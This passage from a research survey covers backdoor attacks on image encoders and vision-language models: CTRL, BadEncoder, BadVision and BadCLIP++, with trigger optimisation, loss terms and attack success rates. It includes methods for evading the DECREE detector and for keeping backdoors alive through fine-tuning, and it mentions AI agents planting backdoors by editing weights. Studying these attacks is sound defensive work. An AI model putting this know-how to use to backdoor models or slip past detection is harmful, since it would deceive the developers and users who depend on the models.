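where $\epsilon$ measures how far the two views fall short of perfect similarity. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 0.04 when the trigger's share is 0.1, rises to 0.55 at a share of 0.78, and drops below zero at 0.95. A very strong trigger therefore defeats itself, because the encoder sees the trigger and little of the target class. Their experiments followed the same curve. As they strengthened the trigger in both training and testing, the ASR climbed to 100 per cent and then fell to zero. In attacks on labelled data, it rises and stays near 100 per cent.

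Poisoned images are also harder to recognise by their behaviour in training when the network learns without labels. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that a network trained with labels usually learns the trigger much faster than the real content, so the loss on poisoned images drops early. In contrastive learning, the loss fell at about the same pace on poisoned and clean images, and their features overlapped.

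### CTRL's trigger and its results

Li and colleagues built the CTRL attack on this reasoning. It separates an image's brightness from its colour, raises a few cosine coefficients in the two colour channels, and converts the result back. The changes lie in high-frequency bands, so CTRL's trigger is not a low-frequency one. On a 32-pixel image, one of the added waves repeats about every 4 pixels and the other alternates at nearly every pixel.

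Almost any crop contains the pattern because it covers the whole image and repeats many times. This gives it an advantage over a patch, which a crop often misses altogether. When the patch was in a fixed corner, its attack success rate (ASR) was no better than chance.

Li and colleagues altered 1 per cent of the training images, for example 500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and trained with three contrastive methods: SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, repeated the experiments and added their own attack. The table gives the ASR range across the three methods. Chance is about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on the other two datasets.

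| Attack, with 1% of images altered | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at random positions, run by Li and colleagues | 33–53% | 4–6% | 6–10% |
| CTRL, original results | 62–85% | 42–84% | 20–39% |
| CTRL, repeated by Sun and colleagues | 24–35% | 53–86% | 36–47% |
| Optimised trigger, Sun and colleagues | 85–95% | 86–92% | 96–99.8% |

The abstract of the CTRL paper gives an attack success rate of at least 99 per cent. Li and colleagues reached that figure on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR by making the trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. An attacker can do this because the test-time strength does not affect training, but the stronger trigger is easier to see.

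Sun and colleagues attribute the large difference between the repeated and original CTRL results to the victim's training procedure. Their encoders classified about 90 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against about 80 per cent in the original. An attacker who poisons data cannot choose that procedure, so the published attack success rate of a fixed trigger is a poor guide to how well it will work against a particular developer.

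CTRL also affected tasks other than the one it targeted. Li and colleagues pretrained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, then used it to train a classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier labelled 55.7 per cent of clean images correctly and 20.5 per cent of triggered ones. When the new task lacked the target class, triggered images tended to be classified as something similar, such as "bus" when the target was "truck". Because a VLM answers open questions, the backdoor would probably shift its descriptions towards the target, though these experiments only tested classifiers.

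### Optimising the trigger

Sun and colleagues point to an obstacle besides augmentation. Contrastive learning pushes the vectors of different pictures apart, including those of poisoned pictures that share a trigger, but the attacker needs those vectors to be grouped together.

They solve this by designing the trigger against a simulated victim. One loop trains a substitute encoder on poisoned data, with augmentation, as a developer would. The other adjusts a small network that generates triggers, so that triggered images stay close to target-class images in the substitute's features. The loops alternate, and they regularly reset the substitute to random weights so that the search does not get stuck on a mediocre solution. Both loops are necessary. With SimSiam as the victim, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 84.6 per cent with both, 17.4 per cent without the simulated training, and about 12 per cent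 without the trigger optimisation.

The attack changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. Although Sun and colleagues optimised the trigger on an older type of network, the attack also reached an ASR of 82.7 per cent on ImageNet-100 against a vision transformer, the type of network that most VLMs use as an encoder.

Their blurring test is the most relevant to low-frequency triggers. With SimSiam on ImageNet-100, CTRL had an ASR of 35.62 per cent under the usual augmentations. When the victim added random Gaussian blur, CTRL's ASR fell to 1.04 per cent, which is chance, while the optimised trigger's was still 99.13 per cent. CTRL's drop is expected, because blur erases fine patterns. The optimised trigger's simulated training included blur, and Sun and colleagues describe the trigger as a global pattern that resembles the picture's content. They do not report its spectrum, so its survival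 does not show that smooth triggers survive in general.

### Triggers that resemble augmentations

Invisible triggers designed for labelled data often fail on self-supervised encoders. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several, including a slight warping of the image and colour filters like those on Instagram. These triggers had a high ASR on models trained with labels. On self-supervised encoders, the ASR over six combinations of datasets averaged 26 and 21 per cent for the two colour filters and 29 per cent for CTRL's trigger. A faint noise pattern computed separately for each image averaged 11 per cent on an encoder pretrained on ImageNet.

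Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give an image and its augmented copies the same vector. If a trigger is one of the augmentations, a perfectly trained encoder must give the triggered image the same vector as the clean one, so no backdoor can exist. Real encoders are imperfect, but they also learn to ignore changes that only resemble the augmentations. In one test, an encoder pretrained with SimCLR could barely distinguish warped images from augmented ones. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overlap for CTRL's trigger.

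Li and colleagues say that CTRL works because of overlapping features, which seems to contradict this, but they mean a different overlap. CTRL needs triggered images to overlap with the target class. It works less well when they overlap with augmented copies of the original picture, because the encoder then gives the trigger little weight. CTRL's moderate ASR is consistent with both effects acting at once.

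Zhang and colleagues' own attack, INACTIVE, trains a network to generate a trigger for each image. The training makes triggered images differ more from augmented ones in hue, saturation and brightness, while keeping each triggered image close to the original. The average ASR was 99.09 per cent, at a PSNR of about 36 dB for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. Removing the loss term that separates the trigger from the augmentations reduced the ASR on one task from 99.58 to 67.84 per cent.

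In INACTIVE, however, the attacker retrains a finished encoder rather than poisoning data, and knows which augmentations its developer used. The earlier failures also come from experiments in which the attacker tampered with the encoder. Such an attacker can undo what the encoder learned from augmentation, because the developer's training is over. In a poisoning attack, the augmentations keep acting until pretraining ends, so the constraint is probably tighter. Poisoning can still succeed, as CTRL shows.

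### A slow wave under each augmentation

None of these experiments used a deliberately low-frequency trigger, but one can calculate how augmentation would affect such a trigger. The table compares the earlier brightness wave, which has 2 cycles across a 224-pixel image and an amplitude of 8 levels, with the 56-cycle wave of the same amplitude. The crop is a square covering 8 per cent of the image, the smallest that Zhang and colleagues list for BYOL. Brightness and contrast each change by up to 40 per cent, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

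| Augmentation | 2 cycles per image | 56 cycles per image |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to 8% of the area, then enlarge | About 0.6 of a cycle, which looks like shading | About 16 cycles, still visible as stripes |
| Change brightness and contrast | Amplitude between about 3 and 16 levels | The same |
| Convert to greyscale | Brightness wave stays, colour wave disappears | The same |
| Gaussian blur, width 2 pixels | 99% of the amplitude left | 0.7% left, or about 67% if the crop came first |

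Cropping does the most damage to the slow wave. A square crop with 8 per cent of the image's area has sides 28 per cent as long, so it contains about half a cycle of a 2-cycle wave. Depending on its position, the crop grows brighter from left to right, grows darker, or has a faint bright band in the middle. Two views of the same picture can therefore show opposite gradients. Training pulls their vectors together, which teaches the encoder to ignore the direction of the shading. A fine wave looks like stripes in every crop. CTRL relies on a pattern that is both global and repetitive, whereas the 2-cycle wave is global but hardly repeats.

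Changes in brightness preserve the wave's shape but may teach the encoder to ignore it. A 40 per cent change shifts a mid-grey pixel by about 51 levels, far more than the trigger's 8. The impossibility proof does not strictly apply to the wave, because brightness changes are uniform across the picture and the wave is a gradient. But an encoder that ignores large uniform changes might well ignore small gradual ones too, and the poor results of the colour filters also suggest this.

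Greyscale conversion removes CTRL's colour trigger but would leave a brightness wave in place. Li and colleagues converted each view with a probability of 20 per cent, so in 36 per cent of cases at least one of the two views lost the trigger.

The collapse of CTRL suggests that blur preserves low-frequency waves better than high-frequency ones. But when the training program enlarges a small crop before blurring it, the enlargement stretches a high-frequency wave, which then survives much better.

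Li and colleagues expect lower frequencies to make CTRL more effective but easier to see, whereas Yue and colleagues say that networks learn higher-frequency triggers more easily. Both may be right, since a fine pattern can be easier to learn if it reaches the encoder intact, while a coarse one can be more likely to reach it intact. Neither group supports its view with an experiment that varies only the frequency.

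Yue and colleagues ran the closest published test. Among the frequencies that common filters barely change, they preferred those whose strength varies most between photographs. By the 1/f rule, this should favour lower frequencies. Their ASR above 90 per cent came from pretraining encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR and with MoCo v2, another contrastive method, and testing them on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and traffic signs. The triggered CIFAR-10 images had a PSNR of about 24 dB, so the trigger was considerably stronger than the 33 dB wave in the table.

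### Heavy augmentation compared with CLIP's

CLIP's pretraining should preserve a low-frequency wave much better. OpenAI's only augmentation was a random square crop of the resized image, without colour changes, greyscale or blur. Zhang and colleagues list the same colour changes for CLIP as for SimCLR, but these are settings in their own attack, not OpenAI's recipe. If a photograph is one and a half times as wide as it is high, the square crop keeps two-thirds of its width. A wave with 2 cycles across the full width therefore keeps about 1.3 of them, and a wave with 2 cycles from top to bottom keeps both.

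A low-frequency wave also survives resizing better than a fine pattern. Web photographs are usually larger than the encoder's input, and shrinking them removes patterns only a pixel or two wide, but a wave with 2 cycles per image still has 2 cycles afterwards.

CLIP's training signal also differs from that of contrastive learning on images alone, which trains the encoder to ignore lighting and colour because these differ between the two views of an image. Captions often mention lighting and colour, as in "a red car at sunset", so CLIP's training encourages the encoder to keep that information. A false caption also links the trigger directly to the target, so the trigger doesn't need to look the same in two different crops.

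For these reasons, an attacker would probably find a low-frequency trigger easier to plant through false captions than through unlabelled images, and would need a smaller share of the data, though how much smaller is unknown. The 0.01 per cent rate comes from an attack that used a high-contrast patch. On the score used in Yang and colleagues' *Checkerboard*, a 2-cycle wave stands out from natural images hundreds of times less than a 56-cycle wave of equal strength, so 300 pairs may be far too few for a faint gradient.

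## Altering a pretrained vision encoder before it is shared

An attacker can fine-tune a pretrained encoder and republish it instead of poisoning the pretraining data. The attacker chooses which features the encoder should produce for a triggered image and can test the result before publishing it.

### BadEncoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an early attack of this kind. The attacker may be a company that tampers with its own encoder, or an outsider who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Either attacker needs some unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target, called the reference, but not the data that a customer later uses to build a classifier on the encoder.

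The attack has two aims. Triggered images must get features like those of the reference, and clean images must keep the features they had. Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $f'$ the altered one, $x\oplus e$ an image $x$ with the trigger $e$ added, and $r$ the reference. The cosine similarity $s$ is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For one target, the training minimises

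$$
L=-\operatorname{avg}_x s\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big)-\lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)-\lambda_2\operatorname{avg}_x s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)
$$

where the averages run over the attacker's images, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. The left-hand term pulls triggered images towards the reference. Because the altered encoder produces both vectors in that term, training could also bring them together by moving the reference away from its own class. The middle term prevents this by keeping the reference where the clean encoder placed it. The right-hand term does the same for ordinary images.

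Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time on small photographs, with "truck" as the target and a white square in the corner as the trigger. With all three terms, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7 per cent. Without the left-hand term it fell to 9 per cent, roughly chance, and without the middle term it fell to 59 per cent. Removing the right-hand term cut accuracy on clean images from 76 to 50 per cent. It also cut the ASR to 9 per cent, because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference truck.

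The attack's success also depended on the reference image. Of three truck pictures from the web, one gave an ASR of 99.7 per cent, but the others gave 11.6 and 0.2 per cent because the customer's classifier misclassified them. Using all three together gave 99.2 per cent, so an attacker who cannot see the classifier can compensate by collecting several references.

The method also worked on OpenAI's released CLIP encoder. Jia and colleagues had no access to CLIP's training data, so they used CIFAR-10 images instead. In zero-shot classification the ASR was at least 99.8 per cent on three datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The ASR overstates the attack's effect on one of the datasets, photographs of house numbers, because the unaltered CLIP already assigned 54 per cent of the triggered images to the target digit.

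Zhang and colleagues used BadEncoder's method to plant triggers that look more natural than a white square, which is easy to see. The average ASRs were low, but individual results varied widely. CTRL's frequency trigger reached 98 per cent on traffic signs with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, but 3 per cent on house numbers with one pretrained on STL-10. The ASR of an Instagram colour filter ranged from 1 to 73 per cent. Even an attacker who controls the encoder therefore cannot rely on a natural-looking trigger chosen in advance.

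### The detailed features that a VLM uses

All these experiments ended in a classifier, which only has to put an image on the correct side of a boundary between classes. An attacker who wants a VLM to describe a particular false scene needs to control far more of the encoder's output.

Liu and Zhang measured how close data poisoning comes to this. They planted backdoors in CLIP encoders using Carlini and Terzis's attack, which relies on false captions, and BadCLIP, which poisons image-caption pairs using an optimised patch. They then added the triggers to 4,000 photographs and computed the average cosine similarity between the photographs' features and those of a target picture. The table gives the results for photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset.

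| Encoder | No attack | Carlini and Terzis | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.232 | 0.265 | 0.244 |

The largest rise in similarity was about 0.03. When Liu and Zhang instead fine-tuned a larger CLIP encoder directly, the similarity rose by 0.56, from 0.286 to 0.850.

They give two reasons why poisoning fails. Much of the target's detail is lost, because CLIP's loss compares only short summary vectors and a caption such as "a cat on a rug" omits the colour of the rug and the layout of the room. The poisoner can also link the trigger to a caption but cannot choose or predict which internal features the encoder uses to make that link.

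This test is stricter than the poisoning attacks were designed to pass, since both target a word rather than a particular picture. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting triggered images, reports that BadCLIP made a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder label 99.99 per cent of triggered photographs as "banana". An attack can thus control a classification almost completely while barely moving the detailed features towards any one image. Liu and Zhang report no VLM results for the poisoned encoders, but a VLM built on one might still mention the target word more often, even if it did not describe the target scene.

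### How BadVision finds its trigger

BadVision, Liu and Zhang's own attack, aims to make the VLM respond as if it were looking at a chosen target picture whenever the trigger is present, whatever the user asks. Its false answers can therefore fit the conversation, unlike the fixed phrases inserted by earlier attacks. In one example, a driver's-view photograph shows vehicles stopped at a red light, and the target is a tree-lined road. Asked whether it can keep its speed, the clean model answers that it must slow down. With the trigger present, the backdoored model answers yes and describes the tree-lined road.

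With a trigger such as a white square, the encoder's weights have to change considerably before it treats the square as, for example, a cat. Large changes tend to damage clean performance and make the backdoor easier to detect. Liu and Zhang therefore look for a trigger that already points towards the target before they change any weights. They freeze the clean encoder $f_0$, start from random noise, and adjust it to solve

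$$
\Delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f_0(x\oplus\Delta),\,f_0(t)\big)
$$

Here $t$ is the target picture and $X$ is the attacker's image collection. The condition under "max" lets the noise change each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The same pattern $\Delta^{*}$ has to work on every image. Even if it changed every value by the full 8 levels, the altered image would have a PSNR of about 30 dB.

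The best trigger and the best encoder weights depend on each other, so ideally an attacker would optimise both together. Liu and Zhang approximate this in two stages, optimising the trigger first and then the weights.

Adding comparable noise to photographs raised their average similarity to the target from 0.29 to 0.56 even when CLIP was left unaltered. The target then appeared in 10 to 53 per cent of LLaVA's captions, depending on the test set. On EVA, the other encoder attacked, noise alone succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time.

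### The three loss terms

With the trigger fixed, Liu and Zhang fine-tune the encoder from $f_0$ to $f'$ by minimising $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_e+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_u+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_f$, where

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_e&=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f'(x\oplus\Delta^{*}),\,f_0(t)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_u&=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f'(x),\,f_0(x)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_f&=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f'(x\oplus\delta^{*}),\,f_0(x\oplus\delta^{*})\big)
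\end{aligned}
$$

The effectiveness term $\mathcal{L}_e$ pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the target image. In BadEncoder, the altered encoder computes the reference's features, so they can drift during training. Here, the clean encoder computes the target's features once, so they stay fixed without an extra term.

The utility term $\mathcal{L}_u$ keeps the features of clean images unchanged, so a VLM works normally when no trigger is present. The right-hand term of BadEncoder's loss serves the same purpose.

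The trigger-focus term $\mathcal{L}_f$ is meant to evade detection. Training on only the other two terms makes an encoder so sensitive that many small noise patterns, not only the real trigger, push the features of different pictures into one cluster. A detector can search for such a pattern without knowing the trigger. Liu and Zhang run a similar search at each training step, looking for the noise $\delta^{*}$ that clusters the features most strongly, with a penalty for resembling the real trigger. The trigger-focus term then trains the encoder to respond to this noise as the clean encoder would.

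DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes different images look alike to an encoder, and flags the encoder if the pattern's size is below 0.1 of the maximum possible. It did not flag the encoders altered by BadVision. The altered CLIP encoder scored 0.220, close to the clean one's 0.223, and the altered EVA encoder scored 0.498. DECREE did flag BadEncoder's versions of both encoders, which scored below 0.1.

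Liu and Zhang also ran the attack on CLIP with parts missing. With the full method, the similarity of triggered images to the target was 0.851 and DECREE's score was 0.220. With the trigger search but no trigger-focus term, the similarity was 0.809, but the score fell to 0.051, low enough for DECREE to flag the encoder. Using random noise as the decoy raised the score only to 0.093. Adding the trigger-focus term without the trigger search lowered the score from 0.181 to 0.072, which fits their explanation poorly. The term seems to hide the backdoor only in combination with an optimised trigger.

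### Results in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4

Liu and Zhang attacked two encoders from different families. CLIP ViT-L, which takes 336-by-336-pixel images, was trained on image-caption pairs and is part of the VLM LLaVA-1.5. EVA ViT-G/14, which they chose to represent masked reconstruction, is part of MiniGPT-4. The attacker used 5,000 images from PASCAL VOC, a public set of everyday photographs. Liu and Zhang report that BadCLIP's poisoning attack used 500,000.

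An attack counted as successful if the VLM's caption contained the main idea of the target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The table shows the results for COCO photographs. Without an attack, the similarity between an ordinary photograph and the target was 0.286 for CLIP and 0.506 for EVA.

| Encoder and VLM | Attack | Similarity of triggered images to the target | Similarity of clean images to their original features | ASR |
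|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 | Noise only, encoder unaltered | 0.548 | unchanged | 21% |
| CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 | BadEncoder | 0.588 | 0.550 | 2% |
| CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 | BadVision | 0.850 | 0.952 | 100% |
| EVA, MiniGPT-4 | Noise only, encoder unaltered | 0.542 | unchanged | 3% |
| EVA, MiniGPT-4 | BadEncoder | 0.722 | 0.878 | 99% |
| EVA, MiniGPT-4 | BadVision | 0.759 | 0.881 | 99% |

Across all five test sets, BadVision's ASR was 100 per cent with LLaVA and 98 to 99 per cent with MiniGPT-4. BadEncoder did as well on EVA but failed on CLIP, where it damaged the encoder and LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO photographs dropped from 91.2 to 3.5. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, the smaller encoder, lacked the capacity to learn this backdoor and keep its normal function. Jia and colleagues' near-perfect results on CLIP therefore did not carry over to a VLM, although the comparison is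 inexact because Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to the new setting and used a different version of CLIP.

The trigger also affected tasks other than captioning. Liu and Zhang tested LLaVA on eight benchmarks: three for captions, two for general questions about images, and three for whether a given object is in the picture. They report an average relative error of 77.6 per cent when the trigger was present, but the individual scores in their supplement imply a fall of about 86 per cent. They do not explain the difference. Scores on the captions and object questions dropped almost to zero. Accuracy on the two general-question benchmarks fell from 62 and 79 per cent to about 35 per cent, but more than a third of those questions had only two possible answers. The model answered 54 per cent of these correctly, compared with 15 per cent of the open-ended ones.

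MiniGPT-4 lost less, about 45 per cent on average by the same calculation. Its captions failed as completely as LLaVA's, but its accuracy on one set of questions fell only from 26.8 to 25.6 per cent, because the clean model already got most of them wrong.

Liu and Zhang report that LLaVA lost an average of 1.4 points on clean images. Most of the loss came from captioning, where scores fell by 4 to 5 points from the clean model's 72 to 91. A developer might notice this by comparing the altered encoder with the original, but a developer who had only the altered copy could not make that comparison.

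A variant without a target picture pushes a triggered image's features away from their normal position. This attack took two hours, compared with eight for the targeted version. With the trigger present, LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 91.2 to 2.4, and its answers included meaningless fragments. Clean caption scores rose slightly, and DECREE did not flag the encoder (score 0.157).

Another group rebuilt the targeted attack for *BackdoorIDS*, using an aeroplane as the target and a different image collection for fine-tuning. With the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, 99 of 100 triggered photographs produced captions mentioning an aeroplane. The clean caption score on COCO was 85.3, close to the 86.6 in Liu and Zhang's experiment. The original result is therefore unlikely to have depended on one favourable target.

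Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues found in *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) that AI agents can plant a backdoor in a finished VLM by editing its weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model.

### Swapping the encoder into a finished VLM

Liu and Zhang describe their VLMs as "built on" the altered encoders. They may have trained a projector and a language model on the altered encoder's features, as a developer would, or they may have replaced the original encoder in a finished LLaVA or MiniGPT-4 with the altered one.

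The evidence suggests that Liu and Zhang swapped the encoder, though they never say so outright. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes any training of a projector or language model. In comparing the resources that attacks require, they count 0.6 billion trained parameters for BadVision and 7.1 billion for two attacks that poison the tuning data of the whole VLM. They also report that the backdoor works in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA "with no further backdoor training", with an ASR of 100 per cent, and list no training time or memory for that model.

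The utility term keeps the features of clean images nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95 for CLIP, so the altered encoder can replace the original without retraining the projector. The two sizes of LLaVA use the same encoder, so the attack transfers between them unchanged. ImgTrojan, which attacks the tuning data, had to be redone for the larger model, and its ASR dropped from 86 to 66 per cent.

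If this reading is right, the 98 to 100 per cent figures describe VLMs whose other parts had finished training before the encoder changed. A developer who downloads the altered encoder would normally train a new projector on it, and then often tune the language model. If the encoder stays frozen, there is good reason to expect the backdoor to persist, because a triggered photograph has features similar to those of the target picture. If the target is a cat, a projector that learns to pass on cat pictures correctly should also pass on the triggered photograph as a cat. But the similarity is only 0.85 for CLIP and 0.76 for EVA, so the new projector might respond to the remaining difference and pass on the photograph as something else.

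Liu and Zhang did test further training of the encoder by itself, fine-tuning the altered CLIP on 30,000 clean Flickr images for three epochs. The similarity of triggered images to the target fell from 0.85 to 0.79, and the average ASR fell from 100 to 94 per cent. They do not state the training objective, and the training did not include instructions or answers, so the test is weaker evidence about instruction tuning than the high ASR suggests. Other attacks are designed for later training from the start. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, the attacker conceals the backdoor before release and fine-tuning brings it back.

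### Noise without a frequency limit

BadVision's trigger is faint, but Liu and Zhang did not design it to be low-frequency. Their search limits how much each colour value may change, but not how quickly the pattern may vary from one pixel to the next. They do not report the trigger's frequency spectrum.

Liu and Zhang acknowledge that images often change as they spread online and that these changes may destroy the trigger. They leave open how to make an imperceptible trigger that survives them. A low-frequency trigger would survive blurring and compression better than fine noise of the same strength, as the tests on image classifiers showed.

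A frequency limit would, however, make the first stage of the attack harder. The search can adjust about 339,000 values in a noise pattern for a 336-pixel colour image, but 243 in a pattern made only of waves with at most 4 cycles in each direction. With fewer values to adjust, the search would probably find a trigger whose features lie further from the target, and the fine-tuning would have to change the encoder more to make up the difference. Larger changes, by Liu and Zhang's reasoning, reduce performance on clean images and are easier to detect.

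Their results with the white square, which was also not optimised, suggest that the outcome would depend on the encoder. The attack relied entirely on fine-tuning, which succeeded 99 per cent of the time on EVA with little extra damage but ruined the CLIP encoder. DECREE detected the backdoor in both encoders.

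## What happens to the backdoor during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning changes a VLM's weights so that good answers to questions about images become more probable. The attacker considered here cannot alter the tuning examples, so they do not contain the trigger. What happens to the backdoor then depends largely on whether the developer trains the encoder along with the rest of the model.

### When the developer freezes the encoder

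For an image $x$, a question $q$ and a good answer $y$, instruction tuning lowers the loss

$$
-\log p_{\psi}\big(y\mid g_{\phi}(f'(x)),\,q\big)
$$

where $f'$ is the backdoored encoder, $g_{\phi}$ the projector and $p_{\psi}$ the probability that the language model assigns to the answer. If the encoder is frozen, training changes only the projector's weights $\phi$ and the language model's weights $\psi$. The features of a triggered photograph, $f'(x\oplus\Delta)$, are exactly the same after tuning as before. The backdoor can disappear only if the projector or the language model learns to disregard those features.

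Clean instruction-tuning examples strengthen the link between image features and answers that the attacker relies on. If the attacker's target is a cat, the tuning data pair the features of real cat photographs with answers that mention cats. To break the link, the data would have to pair cat-like features with answers that describe something else.

This argument requires the triggered features to be close to those of the target. For two vectors of equal length $R$ and cosine similarity $s$, the distance is

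$$
R\sqrt{2-2s}
$$

In Liu and Zhang's attack on CLIP, the similarity to the target was 0.85 for triggered photographs and 0.286 for ordinary ones, which puts their features about $0.55R$ and $1.19R$ from the target. On EVA the gap was narrower, $0.69R$ against $0.99R$, but the attack still succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

If the projector's output never changes more than $K$ times as fast as its input, the tokens of a triggered photograph are at most $0.55KR$ from the target's tokens. The other 28 per cent of the squared length points in other directions, and a newly trained projector might amplify some of them. Clean images constrain the projector only in the directions in which clean features vary, so its response in directions that only triggered images use depends mostly on its random starting weights.

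The argument may be weaker for low-frequency triggers. Ordinary photographs almost never contain a pattern like BadVision's optimised noise, but many contain soft shadows and uneven lighting. If the encoder responds even partly to natural shading, it moves the features of some clean tuning images towards the target. The answers for those images describe the real scene, so the projector and the language model would learn to discount the shift. An attacker could reduce this effect by training the encoder to ignore shading that resembles the trigger, as Liu and Zhang do with decoy noise. No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of natural shading.

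### New classifiers on frozen features

Researchers have tested part of this argument by training a simple classifier, instead of a projector and a language model, on a backdoored encoder's frozen features. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared twelve earlier attacks with their own on OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50. Most of the attacks altered 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs, with "banana" as the target. The table gives the ASR for five of these attacks on ImageNet, in zero-shot classification and with a new linear classifier.

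| Attack | Trigger | Zero-shot ASR | ASR with a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| SIG | Sine-wave stripes | 89.5% | 0.0% |
| BadEncoder | Small patch | 89.0% | 1.4% |
| BadCLIP | Optimised patch | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Optimised patch resembling a QR code | 99.99% | 87.4% |

SIG's stripes are the closest of these to a low-frequency trigger. The SIG backdoor was strong in zero-shot classification but had no effect on the new classifier, although the encoder had not changed. In the same kind of test with a CLIP ViT-B/32, which is more like the encoders in VLMs, the attack success rate was 0.02 per cent for SIG and 98.7 per cent for BadCLIP++.

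The difference probably comes from how the two methods classify images. In zero-shot classification, a triggered image only has to lie near the target's caption, and training with a false caption pulls it there. A new classifier is trained on images, so it learns where photographs of bananas lie. A trigger can move an image towards the word "banana" without moving it close to any real banana photograph. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ also pull triggered images towards photographs of the target, and both kept most of their effect.

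Like the new classifier, a projector learns from the features of real images. The frozen-encoder argument is therefore strongest for backdoors that imitate the features of a target picture, as BadVision's does. It is weaker for backdoors that rely only on false captions, and poisoned pretraining is more likely to produce this kind.

*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) audited five CLIP backdoors across different uses of the model. The study kept each backdoored CLIP ViT-B/32 frozen and ran most tests on CIFAR-10. Three of the backdoors, BadEncoder, BadCLIP and Carlini and Terzis's attack, succeeded almost every time when a classifier used the image features, which is the task they were designed for. In image-text retrieval, which ranks candidates by how well image and text match, the same three had a success rate of 0.0001.

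Xiang and colleagues located each backdoor by pairing a clean CLIP encoder with a backdoored one. For these three attacks, a backdoored image encoder with a clean text encoder kept the success rate above 0.999. The reverse combination gave about 0.1, which is chance for ten classes. VLMs of the LLaVA type take only the image encoder from CLIP, so they could inherit these backdoors but not BadTextTower, the audit's own attack, which alters only the text encoder. In the audit's targeted retrieval test, BadTextTower ranked the target first every time, but its success rate was 0.0017 when a system used only image features.

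The audit's result for new classifiers seems to contradict that of Liang and colleagues, who found that BadEncoder almost disappeared. BadEncoder had an ASR of 4 per cent with their CIFAR-10 classifier, but Xiang and colleagues measured nearly 100 per cent. This is probably because the audit's backdoors were built for CIFAR-10 and tested on it, whereas most of those used by Liang and colleagues came from web images and captions. An attacker who can anticipate the later task has a considerable advantage. Neither group built a VLM from its encoders.

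### How clean training weakens a backdoor

When a developer also trains the encoder, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL, the encoder's response to the trigger can change even though no training image contains the trigger. The same weights process clean and triggered images, so adjusting them for clean images also shifts the features of triggered ones.

The effect of a single training step can be written down. Let $g_{\text{ft}}$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data and $\eta$ the learning rate, so that the step changes the weights by $-\eta g_{\text{ft}}$. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered images produce the attacker's output, and $g_{\text{bd}}$ its gradient. Liang and colleagues use the bound

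$$
\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2
$$

where $\kappa$ measures how sharply the backdoor loss curves around the current weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small clean step also helps the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, each step weakens it. If they are perpendicular, only the curvature term remains, and the backdoor can slowly fade as the weights drift out of the region where it works. In a flat region, where $\kappa$ is small, the weights can drift further before that happens.

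A backdoor planted by poisoning is usually vulnerable to instruction tuning. At a low poisoning rate, nearly all of the training signal comes from clean pairs, which pull the features of triggered images back towards their normal positions. Liang and colleagues call this gradient dilution. The few poisoned pairs counteract it during pretraining, but they are absent from instruction tuning.

Fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs affected the tested attacks unevenly. The attack success rate (ASR) of the warping trigger fell from 98 to 32 per cent and that of BadEncoder from 89 to 53 per cent, while SIG's fell only from 89 to 80 per cent. SIG's striped trigger thus still worked after a modest amount of further CLIP training, but not after the move to a new classifier. Fine-tuning also lowered the clean model's ImageNet accuracy from 59.7 to 55.4 per cent. BadVision was more durable than most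 of these attacks, with an ASR of 94 per cent after clean fine-tuning.

### BadCLIP and BadCLIP++

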